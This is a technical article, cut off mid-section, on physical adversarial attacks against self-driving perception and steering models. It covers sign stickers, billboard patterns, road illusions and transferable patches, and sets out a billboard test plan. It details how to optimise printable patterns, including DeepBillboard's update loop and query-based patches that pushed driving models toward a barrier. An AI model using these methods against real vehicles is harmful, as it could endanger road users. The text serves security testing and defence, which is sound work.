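# Physical-world adversarial attacks on autonomous driving: testing with billboards and other roadside objects, and defending the cars

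## How a camera steers a car, and how a printed object can mislead it

A physical attack on an automated car changes an object in the scene, such as a billboard, a traffic sign or a patch of road, so that the car's driving software misreads the scene. The attacker does not directly alter the software or the pixels inside the camera. The object carries an adversarial pattern, which is an image or shape optimised to make a perception or driving model give a wrong output. Researchers put such patterns on stop signs in 2017 and on roadside billboards in 2018. Whether a pattern could affect a particular car depends on how that car turns camera images into steering.

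### From image to steering command

Engineers build driving software in two main ways. A modular driving system detects lanes, signs and other objects, plans a path, and steers in separate steps. An end-to-end driving model is a single trained neural network that turns sensor data into a planned path or control commands. Its simplest form is a steering model, which turns a camera image into a steering angle.

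DAVE-2 is a small steering model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016). The team recorded about 72 hours of human driving with three cameras behind the windshield and logged the driver's steering at the same time. They stored each steering command as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, so that driving straight gives zero instead of an infinite radius. Good drivers rarely drift, so a network trained only on their driving would not learn to correct drift. The team therefore added images that simulate a car off-centre or at a slight angle, and paired each with the command that would bring it back within two seconds. Training adjusted the network to reduce the mean squared difference between its command and the recorded or corrected one.

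The network has nine layers. One normalises the image, five convolutional layers slide small filters across it and respond to local shapes, and three fully connected layers turn those responses into a single number. On the road it used one camera at 30 frames per second, and on a typical New Jersey drive it steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns. *DeepBillboard* (Zhou, Li and colleagues) notes that in a network of this type, each steering command depends only on the current image.

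DAVE-2 learned to steer without being told what a lane is. To find out what the network steers by, Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues (2017) traced its strongest activations back to the image in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, by which time it was called PilotNet. They found lane lines and the bases of parked cars, but also grass and bushes along the edge of the road. Shifting only those regions sideways changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting the background did much less. So things beside the road can and should affect the steering. The team also concluded that the network ignores irrelevant structures, but they studied ordinary scenes, so this is little evidence that it would ignore an image optimised to get a response. An attacker is also limited by the fact that only a crop of the camera image reaches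 the network. In DAVE-2's simulator, that crop is a wide rectangle below the horizon. A billboard entirely outside the crop cannot affect the steering.

In an open-loop test, the tester feeds images to the model and only records the output. In a closed-loop test, the output moves the car and so changes what the camera sees next. Bojarski and colleagues' simulator closed the loop by warping each frame of a recorded drive to match where the network's steering would have put the car. They counted a human intervention whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre. The warp treats everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away, which distorts poles and buildings. It would distort a billboard too, so this would be a poor simulator for testing one.

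In a modular system, the attacker has to get an error past more stages. A hiding attack makes the software miss a real sign or object, and an appearing attack makes it detect one that isn't there, but in both cases the planner still has to act on the mistake. It therefore helps to distinguish model-level success, a wrong output from the network, from system-level success, wrong behaviour of the whole car. Most published work is about the modules. The table of attacks on visual perception in *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 physical attacks: nine on object detectors, three on classifiers, two on trackers and none on steering models. Anyone testing a car needs to know early which design it has, because the design determines what counts as a wrong output.

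### Many small changes, one large error

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, chosen to increase the model's error the most, that makes the model give a wrong answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard explanation of why such inputs exist. A toy steering model is enough to follow it.

Suppose the model takes 40,000 pixel values, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), multiplies each by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05, and adds up the results to get a steering angle in degrees. On an ordinary road image, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the angle stays small. An attacker then raises every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change moves the angle by only 0.0005 degrees, but all 40,000 move it in the same direction,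 for a total of 20 degrees. If the direction of each change were random, the changes would mostly cancel and typically move the angle by about 0.1 degrees. This is why a chosen pattern does much more harm than random camera noise of the same strength.

In general, the output moves by ε·m·n, where ε is the change per pixel, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. With enough pixels, even a tiny ε can move the output a lot.

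A real network is not a plain sum, but one can still compute its gradient, a list of how much the output would change if each pixel rose slightly. (In the toy model the gradient is just the weights.) Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here η is the change to the image x, J is the loss that training reduces, θ is the set of network parameters and y is the correct answer. Each pixel's value changes by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. A simple classifier got 99.9% of altered images wrong on a standard set of handwritten digits when ε was a quarter of the brightness range. Changing a photograph's pixels by about the smallest step in an 8-bit image altered the label a large network gave it. To attack a steering model, the attacker uses the gradient of the steering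 angle instead of the loss.

It is less settled how much of this carries over to deep networks. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes the linear explanation as generally accepted at the time. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation's central assumption, that a network behaves linearly near an image. The assumption did not hold for the tested networks, which were less linear in the gradient-sign direction than in random ones. The toy sum is still a fair picture of how small changes accumulate, and the recipe still works, but attackers usually take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

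An attacker needs access to the network's internals to compute a gradient. Attacks made with that access are called white-box, and attacks made without it are called black-box. A black-box attacker can make a pattern against a different model, called the surrogate, that may also mislead the target; this is called transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues stress that the same adversarial example often misleads networks with different architectures and training data. Of the 14 physical attacks that Li and colleagues list, eight are white-box and six are black-box.

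### What printing does to a pattern

A pattern confined to one object has to be conspicuous to have the same effect. In the toy model, a billboard that fills 2% of the image gives the attacker 800 pixels to change instead of 40,000. Changing each by 0.01 moves the steering angle by only 0.4 degrees. To move it by 20 degrees, as before, the attacker has to change each pixel by 0.5, half the distance from black to white.

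The attack pattern also has to work after it has been printed and then filmed from a moving car. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the obstacles. Distance and angle change continuously as the car approaches, so the same printed dot lands on different pixels, and from far away the camera blends neighbouring dots and loses fine detail. The lighting changes too. The camera may not register very faint differences, and printers can't reproduce every colour. The attacker also can't control the background, which varies from one view to the next, whereas a purely digital attack can alter it freely.

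In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested how well adversarial patterns survive printing and photographing. For *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, they altered 100 stop-sign photographs to fool YOLO, an object detector (a network that draws boxes around objects and labels them). They printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They then measured the destruction rate, the share of working digital patterns that stop working after printing and photographing. For an iterated version of the gradient-sign method, it was 32% at the shorter distance and 86% at the longer one. They also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with the detector running. The detector's results for the adversarial signs were much like those for the clean ones. In one run, it labelled an adversarial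 sign a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others.

From this, Lu and colleagues argued that a moving car gets too many views to be misled. They reasoned that a pattern works only over a narrow range of distances, which the car soon passes through, so a simple majority vote over the frames gives the right answer. But at 1.5 metres YOLO found even the clean printed sign in only 28% of photographs, which left few detections for an attack to prevent. Gradient-sign patterns made against a sign *classifier* were coarser and worked better from further away, which counts against the argument. The vote also requires a modular system with a sign detector, whereas DAVE-2 issues a new command for every frame. A larger weakness is that none of the attacks had been designed for more than one view. Lu and colleagues acknowledged this and asked whether anyone could build a pattern that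 works under most viewing conditions.

### Optimising over many views

The answer came the same month. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation, which optimises the average effect over a whole range of views. With *y*\* for the wrong label the attacker wants, it looks for the pattern x′ that solves

$$\arg\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^{*}\mid t(x'))\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),\,t(x))\big]$$

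T is a distribution of transformations, and each t drawn from it turns the printed object into one possible camera image, in which the object may be rotated, further away, darker or off in colour. The first term is the average log-probability of the wrong label across those images. The second is the average visible difference d from the unaltered object x, and λ sets how much that difference counts. At every step the program draws a batch of views, computes the gradient for each, averages the gradients and adjusts the pattern. Changes that help from one distance but hurt from another cancel out, leaving those that help from most distances. For a steering model, the steering-angle error (the angle with the pattern minus the angle without it) can replace the log-probability.

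Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a toy turtle with a texture made this way and photographed it 100 times from all around. An image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16, and a turtle in 2. A baseball meant to pass for an espresso was labelled an espresso in 59 photographs, something else wrong in 31, and a baseball in 10. The team had found large colour errors in the 3D prints, so they added random colour shifts to T.

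Fooling the camera across a wider range of views generally requires a more visible change to the object. The attack may also fail outside the range the attacker chose. For the turtle, T covered every rotation and a fourfold range of brightness, but the camera distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a far narrower range than a car covers as it drives up to a sign.

### The stop-sign dispute

Eykholt and colleagues designed an attack pattern for road signs that would work on average across real photographs of signs, taken at various distances and angles, and across synthetic changes to the images. A mask confined the pattern to a few patches on the sign, in shapes that pass for graffiti, and a penalty favoured colours that a printer can produce. They used this method to make a set of black and white stickers for a real stop sign.

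The lab test used photographs of the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off-centre. A classifier for US road signs labelled it Speed Limit 45 in all 15. In the field test, a car drove towards the sign along a straight track, starting about 250 feet away and going no faster than 20 mph. The classifier checked every tenth video frame and labelled the sign Speed Limit 45 in 84.8% of them. Against a second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, similar stickers succeeded in 80% of the lab photographs and 87.5% of the frames checked from the drive.

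Eykholt and colleagues cropped the sign out of each image by hand before classification, whereas a car has to find the sign first. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the videos from that experiment. Both found the stickered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu, Sibai and colleagues argue persuasively that a tight crop, resized to 32 by 32 pixels, removes most of the effect of distance and slant, which the pattern was supposed to withstand. A detector draws its own box, never quite accurately, so the pattern reaches the labelling stage in a slightly different place each time. Eykholt and colleagues' own check supports this explanation, though less strongly. With looser, randomly placed crops, the rate for the intended wrong label averaged 70% on the first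 classifier and 60% on the second.

Lu and colleagues cautioned that detectors might not be immune; their point was only that nobody had yet shown an attack that fooled one. Two months later, in December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, made three patterns by minimising Faster R-CNN's average stop-sign score over frames from 12 approach videos. All three reliably fooled the detector when pasted into new videos. When printed and stuck on a real sign, two fooled it only occasionally. The detector missed the sign with the third, far more garish pattern during a drive-by, though the researchers suspect that poor contrast with a tree behind the sign may have helped.

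The sticker group also fooled a detector that month, using a pattern made for YOLO. According to *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), YOLO detected the sign only when the camera was close, and the attack transferred to Faster R-CNN, which the same stickers misled in many frames. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), a full-size poster over the sign hid it from YOLO in 202 of 236 frames indoors (85.6%) and 156 of 215 outdoors (72.5%). Two rectangular stickers hid it in 85.0% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors.

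The general claim that a moving camera defeats these patterns had been disproved by the end of 2017, but part of the argument still holds. The patterns that work are conspicuous, and they do worse outdoors, where YOLO still found the sign in more than a quarter of the poster frames and more than a third of the sticker frames. Whether those detections would let the car stop in time depends on when they occur. If most of them come in the last few feet before the sign, a majority vote across frames would identify the sign too late for the car to brake.

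## Setting the test: which surface, which attacker, which harm

To test whether someone could fool a car, a tester has to decide which object carries the pattern, what the attacker knows about the driving software, and what the car must do for the attack to count as harmful. Published experiments make these choices differently, so their success rates are seldom comparable. Most are also run only on computers. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the sensors and perception software of automated cars and found real-world tests in only 15.

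### Choosing the surface

The time a camera has to see a pattern is roughly the distance at which the pattern becomes visible divided by the car's speed. In DeepBillboard's physical test, Zhou and colleagues drove towards a billboard at 20 mph from 100 feet away, which takes 3.4 seconds. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested patches in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Its highway billboard came into view when the car was about 80 metres away and travelling at 85 km/h, which also gives 3.4 seconds.

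A sign can stay in view for several seconds. The sticker test by Eykholt and colleagues began 250 feet from the stop sign, at least 8.5 seconds away. A picture on the road has much less time to work. *PHANTOM* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) simulated one that misled detectors only within about 10 metres, which a car covers in 1.1 seconds at 20 mph. A pattern on the vehicle ahead stays in view for as long as the car follows it. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a screen on the back of a lead vehicle, so the attacker could also change the pattern during the drive.

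| Surface | Who controls it | Time in view | What it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside billboard | The owner and whoever rents it | About 3.4 s (100 ft at 20 mph, or 80 m at 85 km/h) | A steering model or end-to-end driving model directly; a modular system only through a false or missed detection |
| Traffic sign | The road authority; an attacker has to tamper with it | About 8.5 s (250 ft at 20 mph) | Sign detection and classification, and so the decision to stop or change speed |
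| Road surface | The road authority, though anyone can lay or paint something there | About 1 s for a picture of an object (10 m at 20 mph) | Lane detection and object detection |
| Another vehicle | Its owner | As long as the car follows it | Object detection, tracking and distance estimation; end-to-end driving models |
| Screen | Its operator, or someone who breaks into the display system | Depends on where it is mounted; the image can change on the way | Depends on where it is mounted |

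Traffic lights could have a row too. In *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), a patch directly under a traffic light made a research vehicle's software read red as green while the vehicle was driving itself.

The best of the four reasons Zhou and colleagues give for choosing billboards is that anyone can rent one and decide what it shows. Fernandez and colleagues likewise limit their attacker to existing advertising panels. But someone who rents a billboard can't move it or turn it, so a test with the board in the ideal position for the attack would overstate the danger.

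They also argue that people regard billboards as irrelevant to traffic safety and that no strict rules govern their appearance. They cite no advertising rules, so a tester would have to check the local ones, particularly any on images that resemble traffic signs. The supposed irrelevance can also hinder the attacker, because a modular system normally has no step that uses billboards to steer. The pattern therefore has to cause some other error first, such as detecting a vehicle that isn't there.

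Billboards are large enough for a dashcam to see from many distances and angles, but they may fill only a small part of the image. In the seven recorded scenes that Zhou and colleagues used for their digital tests, the billboard filled 0.4% to 0.8% of the image at its smallest and 0.8% to 8% at its largest. They had also picked scenes in which the whole billboard was visible from the first frame. A steering model's crop may leave the billboard out altogether.

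Their remaining reason is that a billboard can disguise the pattern, which could occupy part of the surface while the rest advertises, say, a museum exhibition. This is plausible, but in the toy model of the previous section, giving half the billboard to ordinary text halves the pattern's effect on the steering angle. The attacker would have to compensate with stronger contrast, which is easier to notice.

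### Stating what the attacker knows

White-box and black-box are reasonably clear terms, but researchers use "grey-box" for at least three different things. Khan and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows the network's architecture but not its weights. Sun and colleagues' grey-box attacker has the weights, or a model that behaves similarly, because they assume that a car's make and model reveal which software it runs. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, apply the term to patterns that transfer from one model to another, which most others call black-box. It is safer to skip the label and state whether the attacker has the architecture and the weights, how many queries are allowed, and whether the attacker can see the car's outputs live.

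DeepBillboard is a white-box attack, meaning it uses the model's weights. A developer can easily run such a test on its own car, and it is harder for the car to withstand than a black-box test. An outsider without the weights has two main options.

One way to design an adversarial patch is to query the model many times. Fernandez and colleagues did this to attack three driving models that describe the scene and recommend an action in words. Their program tested each patch with a small random change added, then with the same change subtracted, and compared the model's two outputs. It repeated this with 20 random changes to estimate the gradient at each of 150 steps. They report about 6,000 queries per patch, but they also say they averaged each candidate over five random views, which would bring the total to about 30,000. On the simulated highway, the models then recommended turning right,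 towards a concrete barrier, in 76% to 82% of frames. To attack a car on sale this way, someone would first need a copy of its software that they could query thousands of times.

The other option is transfer, and optimising against several models at once can improve it. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, present a hiding attack of this kind called AdvAD. It looks for the patch p that minimises

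$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m\,\mathcal{L}_m(\tilde{x},p)$$

Here M is the number of surrogate detectors, x̃ is a training image after random changes to its angle, colour and scale, L_m is the attack loss on detector m, and α_m is that detector's weight. Zhu and colleagues used two surrogates, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. This applies the reasoning of expectation over transformation to models instead of views. A patch trained against several detectors should be more likely to exploit something that detectors have in common.

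They tested the patch on a third detector, SSD, which they had not used to optimise it. The table gives each detector's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score out of 100, on a large set of everyday photographs with a patch on each object. A lower score means a stronger attack.

| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 60.1 | 52.5 | 56.2 |
| Plain white | 53.8 | 45.6 | 52.1 |
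| AdvPatch, optimised on YOLOv5 alone | 25.2 | 33.6 | 37.5 |
| AdvAD, optimised on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 |

SSD scored 20 points lower with AdvAD than with a plain white patch, and about 5 points lower than with AdvPatch. When Zhu and colleagues changed the pair of surrogates, the score of the detector they left out still fell to between 28 and 34. This is good evidence that a patch can transfer to an unseen detector. It is less certain how much of the improvement over AdvPatch comes from the extra surrogate, because the two attacks also differ in other ways and there is no single-detector version of AdvAD to compare. AdvAD also adjusts the weights α during training, but fixing them weakened the attack by less than half a point on every detector. Removing the part of the loss that concerns the object's label made the attack on SSD slightly stronger.

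The photographs were not driving scenes, and the patch sat in the middle of each object it was meant to hide. Zhu and colleagues also printed patches and filmed them indoors and outdoors. They describe the success rates as high but show only example pictures. These results do not establish that a roadside pattern would transfer between steering models. A billboard test can still use the same design, optimising the black-box pattern on at least two surrogate models and leaving the car's own model out of the optimisation.

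### Defining the harm

An attack that fools a network often doesn't change how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection could still have no effect on the whole system once tracking, planning and control were running. The tester therefore needs to define harm as something the car does and set a threshold for it.

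For lane departure, Zhou and colleagues use a threshold of one metre off track, the distance at which DAVE-2's simulator counted a human intervention. They estimate the distance as v·t·sin(Δθ), where v is the speed, t is how long the error lasts and Δθ is the steering-angle error. To move the car one metre in a third of a second, the error has to reach 19.8 degrees at 20 mph but just under 10 degrees at 40 mph, so an angle threshold is of little use unless the speed and duration are also given.

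For a missed sign, *AdROD* (2026) defines three outcomes at a simulated stop sign with a patch. A safe stop ends before the line, a marginal stop ends on it or slightly beyond, and in a missed stop the car never confirms the sign and doesn't brake for it. Without an attack, the car made safe stops at every speed tested, from 20 to 40 km/h. Testers need that kind of baseline to tell a successful attack from ordinary poor braking.

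Needless braking is harder to score because the danger depends on whether another car is close behind. A changed route can involve no dangerous manoeuvre. Sun and colleagues diverted a simulated car to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes while it obeyed the traffic rules. These four harms don't cover everything. In *Off the Rails* (2026), small changes to the camera's pixels made a driving model choose fast forward paths into the vehicle ahead, which a test that recorded only steering would have missed.

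### Patterns that people overlook

Some researchers try to make patterns that a passer-by would not report. Ji and colleagues confine theirs to a thin ring around the edge of a traffic sign, so that the number or symbol in the middle stays clear. The ring's width is 4% of the image's shorter side, and the ring covers less than 10% of the pixels on average. A neural network generates the pattern from the sign's colours and texture, and its training penalises patterns that stand out.

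Ji and colleagues measured stealth with image-similarity scores rather than human observers, so it is unclear how easily people would notice the attack. They also penalised average colour differences only above 12, although they describe differences of 10 or more on the same scale as clearly noticeable.

In digital tests, the edge patches fooled four sign classifiers at peak rates of 80% to 92%. For the physical test, Ji and colleagues printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres, up to 15 degrees off-centre. The classifier they had made the patches for got 78.3% of the photographs wrong. The other three got 43% to 52% wrong, though Ji and colleagues had printed the samples that transferred best in digital tests. All four had classified the clean prints correctly.

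This set-up is much the same as the one Lu and colleagues used in 2017, and it leaves the same gap. An A4 sheet at 1.5 metres looks about as big as a 60-centimetre sign at 4.3 metres, a distance that a car at 30 km/h covers in half a second. Even within that short range, the attack succeeded less often as distance increased. Ji and colleagues also cropped the signs from the images before classifying them, so the objection to Eykholt and colleagues' test applies here too. The result is a reason to include edge patches in a sign test, but it is weak evidence of how they would affect a car that has to decide from 30 metres away whether to stop.

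PHANTOM hides its image through perspective. It uses anamorphic art, a picture stretched across the ground so that it looks upright from one position. Suppose the camera is at height H and the near edge of the picture is at distance d. To look like an object of height h, the picture has to stretch along the road for a length of

$$L=\frac{d\,h}{H-h}$$

If the camera is 1.4 metres up and 8 metres away, a picture of an object that appears 0.7 metres high must stretch along 8 metres of road. The length grows without limit as the apparent height approaches the camera's height, so the illusion can never appear taller than that. From other positions, the picture looks distorted.

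Shuvo and Hossain started with photographs of cars and searched for the distance, width and height at which they most misled YOLOv2. They then tested the result on four other detectors in CARLA. Faster R-CNN mistook the picture for a real vehicle in every frame at 9 metres or closer, while RetinaNet did so only at about 6 metres. Rain reduced the effect but didn't remove it. They argue that a car at 30 to 40 mph would have only 0.4 to 0.6 seconds to react and so would brake hard, risking a rear-end collision. In a separate network simulation, false emergency warnings from cars that had misdetected the picture delayed the safety messages that vehicles send each other.

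All of this was simulated, and wear, dirt and an uneven surface would distort the picture if it were painted on a real road. The argument about braking also depends on the car reacting to a vehicle that appears suddenly within the last 10 metres. If the planner needs several consistent detections before it reacts, the car might already have driven over the picture.

### Optimised patterns and ordinary misreadings

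PHANTOM's picture misleads a detector largely because it looks like a car. Shuvo and Hossain found that one detector's internal responses to the illusion and to the original car image were nearly identical (correlation about 0.97). The error is closer to an ordinary misreading than to the effect of an adversarial pattern. Similarly, when an advertisement shows a stop sign, the detector recognises the sign correctly, but nothing in the software identifies it as only a picture. Projected images and painted walls can cause the same kind of error.

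The two problems need different remedies. Making a network less sensitive to small, coordinated changes will not help it reject a good photograph of a stop sign. To do that, the software has to use context, such as the map or the object's distance. A misreading also needs no attacker, so it may happen on any ordinary drive.

Control images can separate the two effects. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) digitally inserted posters on the road in recorded driving scenes and counted how often a 3D detector reported a vehicle within two metres of the spot. The rate was 1.5% with no poster, 8.0% with a random pattern, 30.4% with a picture of a real vehicle and 62.6% with an optimised poster. Because the ordinary vehicle picture reached nearly half the optimised poster's rate, comparing the optimised poster only with an empty road would have wrongly attributed the whole increase to optimisation.

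### A billboard test, filled in

The specification below is for a car that steers with an end-to-end driving model and one front camera. The distance, speed, lighting and one-metre threshold come from Zhou and colleagues. The other entries are one reasonable way to fill the gaps.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Surface | One printed billboard beside a straight, closed road, at the height, distance and angle of a real advertising site |
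| Approach | From 100 ft away at a steady 20 mph, starting in the lane centre or slightly to either side; the model steers and a safety driver supervises |
| Conditions | Sunny, cloudy and dusk |
| Attacker's knowledge, pattern A | Architecture and weights of the car's model |
| Attacker's knowledge, pattern B | No access to the car's model and no queries; pattern optimised on at least two other models |
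| Controls | Blank billboard; ordinary advertisement; random pattern in similar colours; advertisement that shows a stop sign |
| Harm | The car moves more than 1 m sideways from its average path past the blank billboard, brakes hard for no reason, or needs the safety driver |
| Record | Speed, steering angle, braking and position for every camera frame |
| Runs | 60 for each of the six images, 20 in each lighting condition |
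| Pass | No harm in any run with pattern A or B; report harm with the controls separately, as an ordinary fault |

Readers can check the results because the speed is steady and the record is frame by frame. Fernandez and colleagues report 8 to 12 frames per approach at half-second intervals, but 80 metres at a constant 85 km/h would give only about seven.

Testers should also report the results for each condition separately, because a single average could hide a pattern that works only at dusk. *AdvScene* (2026) does this in reconstructed scenes by keeping one patch fixed and mapping the viewing conditions under which it still works. The number of runs limits what a pass can show. If the runs are independent, 60 without harm show with 95% confidence that the true rate of harm is below about 5%, but the 20 at dusk show only that the rate at dusk is below about 14%.

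## Generating the billboard: the DeepBillboard procedure

DeepBillboard makes the kind of white-box pattern described in the specification above. It takes videos of a blank billboard and the weights of a steering model, and computes one printable image meant to push the steering in the same direction throughout a drive-by. In videos of real drive-bys, the finished billboards shifted the model's average steering angle by 4.9 to 26.4 degrees.

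### Filming a blank board

The tester first paints the board one colour and its four corners a contrasting colour. Zhou and colleagues used a white board with black corners and a golden one with blue corners. They filmed the approach while driving along the lane centre, slightly left of it and slightly right of it. They drove at 10 mph, half the speed of the later test, to collect more frames. At that speed the last 100 feet take 6.8 seconds, so a camera running at 30 frames per second records about 200 frames per pass.

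The painted corners let the program find the board in each frame. Four points are enough because the board is flat, so the positions of its corners determine where every other point on it appears in the image. The public driving videos used in the digital tests had no painted corners, so Zhou and colleagues tracked the billboards with the motion tracker in Adobe After Effects and corrected some frames by hand. Accuracy matters most when the board is far away. The smallest billboard in those videos was 21 by 22 pixels, so a one-pixel error in a corner's position is about 5% of the board's width.

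### From one frame to all of them

For a single frame, the method looks for the pixel change δ that solves

$$\arg\min_{\delta}\;-L\big(f(x+\delta),\,A_x\big)$$

Here x is the camera frame, f is the steering model, f(x + δ) is the angle it outputs for the altered frame, and A_x is a reference angle. L measures the difference between the two angles, so minimising −L maximises that difference.

The reference is normally f(x), the model's output without the pattern. Zhou and colleagues chose this because driving videos don't always include a recorded steering angle, and more than one angle can be acceptable. L therefore measures how much the pattern changes the steering, which is not quite the same as how badly the car steers. If the model was already steering 3 degrees too far left, a pattern that pushed it 3 degrees right would count as an error even though it corrected the steering.

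Solving this for one frame is of little use on the road. The steering model starts afresh with each image, so the next frame can correct a wrong command a thirtieth of a second later. Solving it separately for every frame doesn't help either, because each frame would get its own pattern and the board can only show one. The joint objective therefore looks for a single change Δ to the board itself:

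$$\arg\min_{\Delta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}-L\big(f(x_i+p_i(\Delta)),\,A_i\big)$$

The sum runs over all n frames, and A_i is the reference angle for frame i. The projection p_i places the change to the printed board in frame i at the right size and slant, and leaves everything outside the board unchanged. Δ has no frame index because all the frames share one board.

This is close to expectation over transformation, with filmed frames in place of simulated views. Zhou and colleagues argue that simulated views can miss subtle physical effects. However, DeepBillboard optimises the pattern only for the approaches that someone filmed. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can film every possible approach, and recommend using more videos, which takes more computing time.

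A large sum doesn't guarantee a steady error. Suppose one pattern causes a 30-degree error in ten frames and none in ten others, while a second causes a 15-degree error in all twenty. The two patterns score the same if L is the plain difference between the angles, but the first scores twice as much if L is the squared difference, even though it causes no error in half the frames.

*UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026), a later attack, counteracts this by giving each frame the loss (1/β)·exp(−e/β), where e is the error in the intended direction and β is a constant set to 2. The larger a frame's error already is, the less the loss falls when that error grows further. At e = 2, in the model's output units, the frame's influence on the pattern is 37% of what it was at e = 0, and at e = 10 it is below 1%. The frames that the pattern has not yet affected therefore have the most influence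 on how it changes. UniAda changes the whole camera image, including the sky, so nobody could print its output on a billboard, but a billboard attack could use the same loss.

### One round of updates

The program starts from a board of one colour. In each iteration it shuffles the frames, so that the pattern doesn't settle early on whatever suits the start of the drive, and splits them into batches. For each batch it does the following:

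1. Compute the gradient of the steering angle for each frame. Multiply it by +1 to push the steering left or −1 to push it right.
2. Discard the gradient outside the board, and keep only the k pixels with the most effect.
3. Map those pixels back onto the board, and correct for the lighting in that frame.
4. Where several frames propose different changes to the same board pixel, settle on one value.
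5. Scale the changes, add them to the current pattern, and correct colours that a printer can't produce.
6. Paste the trial pattern into the frames, run the steering model again and add up the steering-angle errors.
7. Keep the trial pattern if the total has grown. Occasionally keep it even if the total hasn't.

Besides choosing a side, the multiplication in step 1 helps avoid two problems. The objectives above reward an error in either direction, so different frames could push the car opposite ways. With a squared loss, the gradient would also be exactly zero at the start, when the output still equals the reference, so the program could not use it to update the billboard. The algorithm avoids both problems by using the signed average of the steering-angle errors, with left positive and right negative.

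### When frames disagree

Step 4 matters because changing the same board pixel can have opposite effects in different frames. Suppose a pixel's gradient is +3 in frame A and −2 in frame B of the same batch. Brightening the pixel would increase the error in A and reduce it in B. Zhou and colleagues implemented three ways to resolve such conflicts.

Their default takes the largest value, so the pixel changes by +3 and frame B's proposal has no effect. (They don't specify whether "largest" refers to the signed value or the size. Both give +3 here, but the results would differ for +2 and −3.) Adding the proposals instead gives +1, a smaller change in the same direction.

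The remaining rule tries each proposal and keeps the one that increases the overall objective most. Suppose that after scaling, the +3 change adds 0.4 degrees to the error in frame A but takes 0.6 degrees from frame B, for a net loss of 0.2. The −2 change takes 0.1 from A and adds 0.3 to B, for a net gain of 0.2. This rule then chooses −2, the opposite direction from the other two rules. The rules can disagree because a gradient only describes very small changes, and the actual step may be large enough for the model to respond differently. To compare the proposals, the program has to run the steering model again.

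For small steps, adding follows from the mathematics, since the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Taking the largest value can produce a change in the wrong direction. If a third frame's value were also −2, the sum would be −1, but the largest-value rule would still apply +3. Zhang and colleagues average the gradients over each batch of five frames, which is the same as adding them and dividing by five.

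The limit k is meant to make such conflicts rarer. Zhou and colleagues require n·k < m, where m is the number of pixels in the board image. For example, with 200 frames and a board image of 20,000 pixels, k has to stay below 100. Every frame could then have its own pixels, but conflicts still occur because the same parts of the board may matter most in many frames. In a frame taken from far away, one camera pixel can also cover several pixels of the board image, so k camera pixels may change more than k board pixels.

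### Accepting a worse pattern

A program that accepts only improvements can get stuck on a pattern that every small change makes worse, even though a much better pattern is several changes away. Simulated annealing is a search method that can escape such a pattern by sometimes accepting changes that make the pattern worse.

In the usual version of simulated annealing, the chance of accepting a worse result shrinks as the search goes on, and it is smaller the worse the result is. Zhou and colleagues' published pseudocode simply draws a random number and accepts the worse pattern if the number is below a value called SA, with no schedule for lowering SA. It also returns the last pattern it accepted, which may not be the best one it found. An implementation can avoid losing the best pattern by storing it separately.

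### Colours a printer can produce

DeepBillboard uses a non-printability score to steer the pattern away from colours that a printer can't reproduce. The score comes from Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, who printed patterned spectacle frames that fooled face recognition in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016). As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes, Sharif's team photographed a printed palette containing a fifth of all RGB colours and treated the colours in the photograph as the printable ones.

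Zhou and colleagues describe a pixel's score as its maximum distance from any printable colour. Their formula, however, is a product:

$$\mathrm{NPS}(p')=\prod_{p\in P}\lvert p'-p\rvert$$

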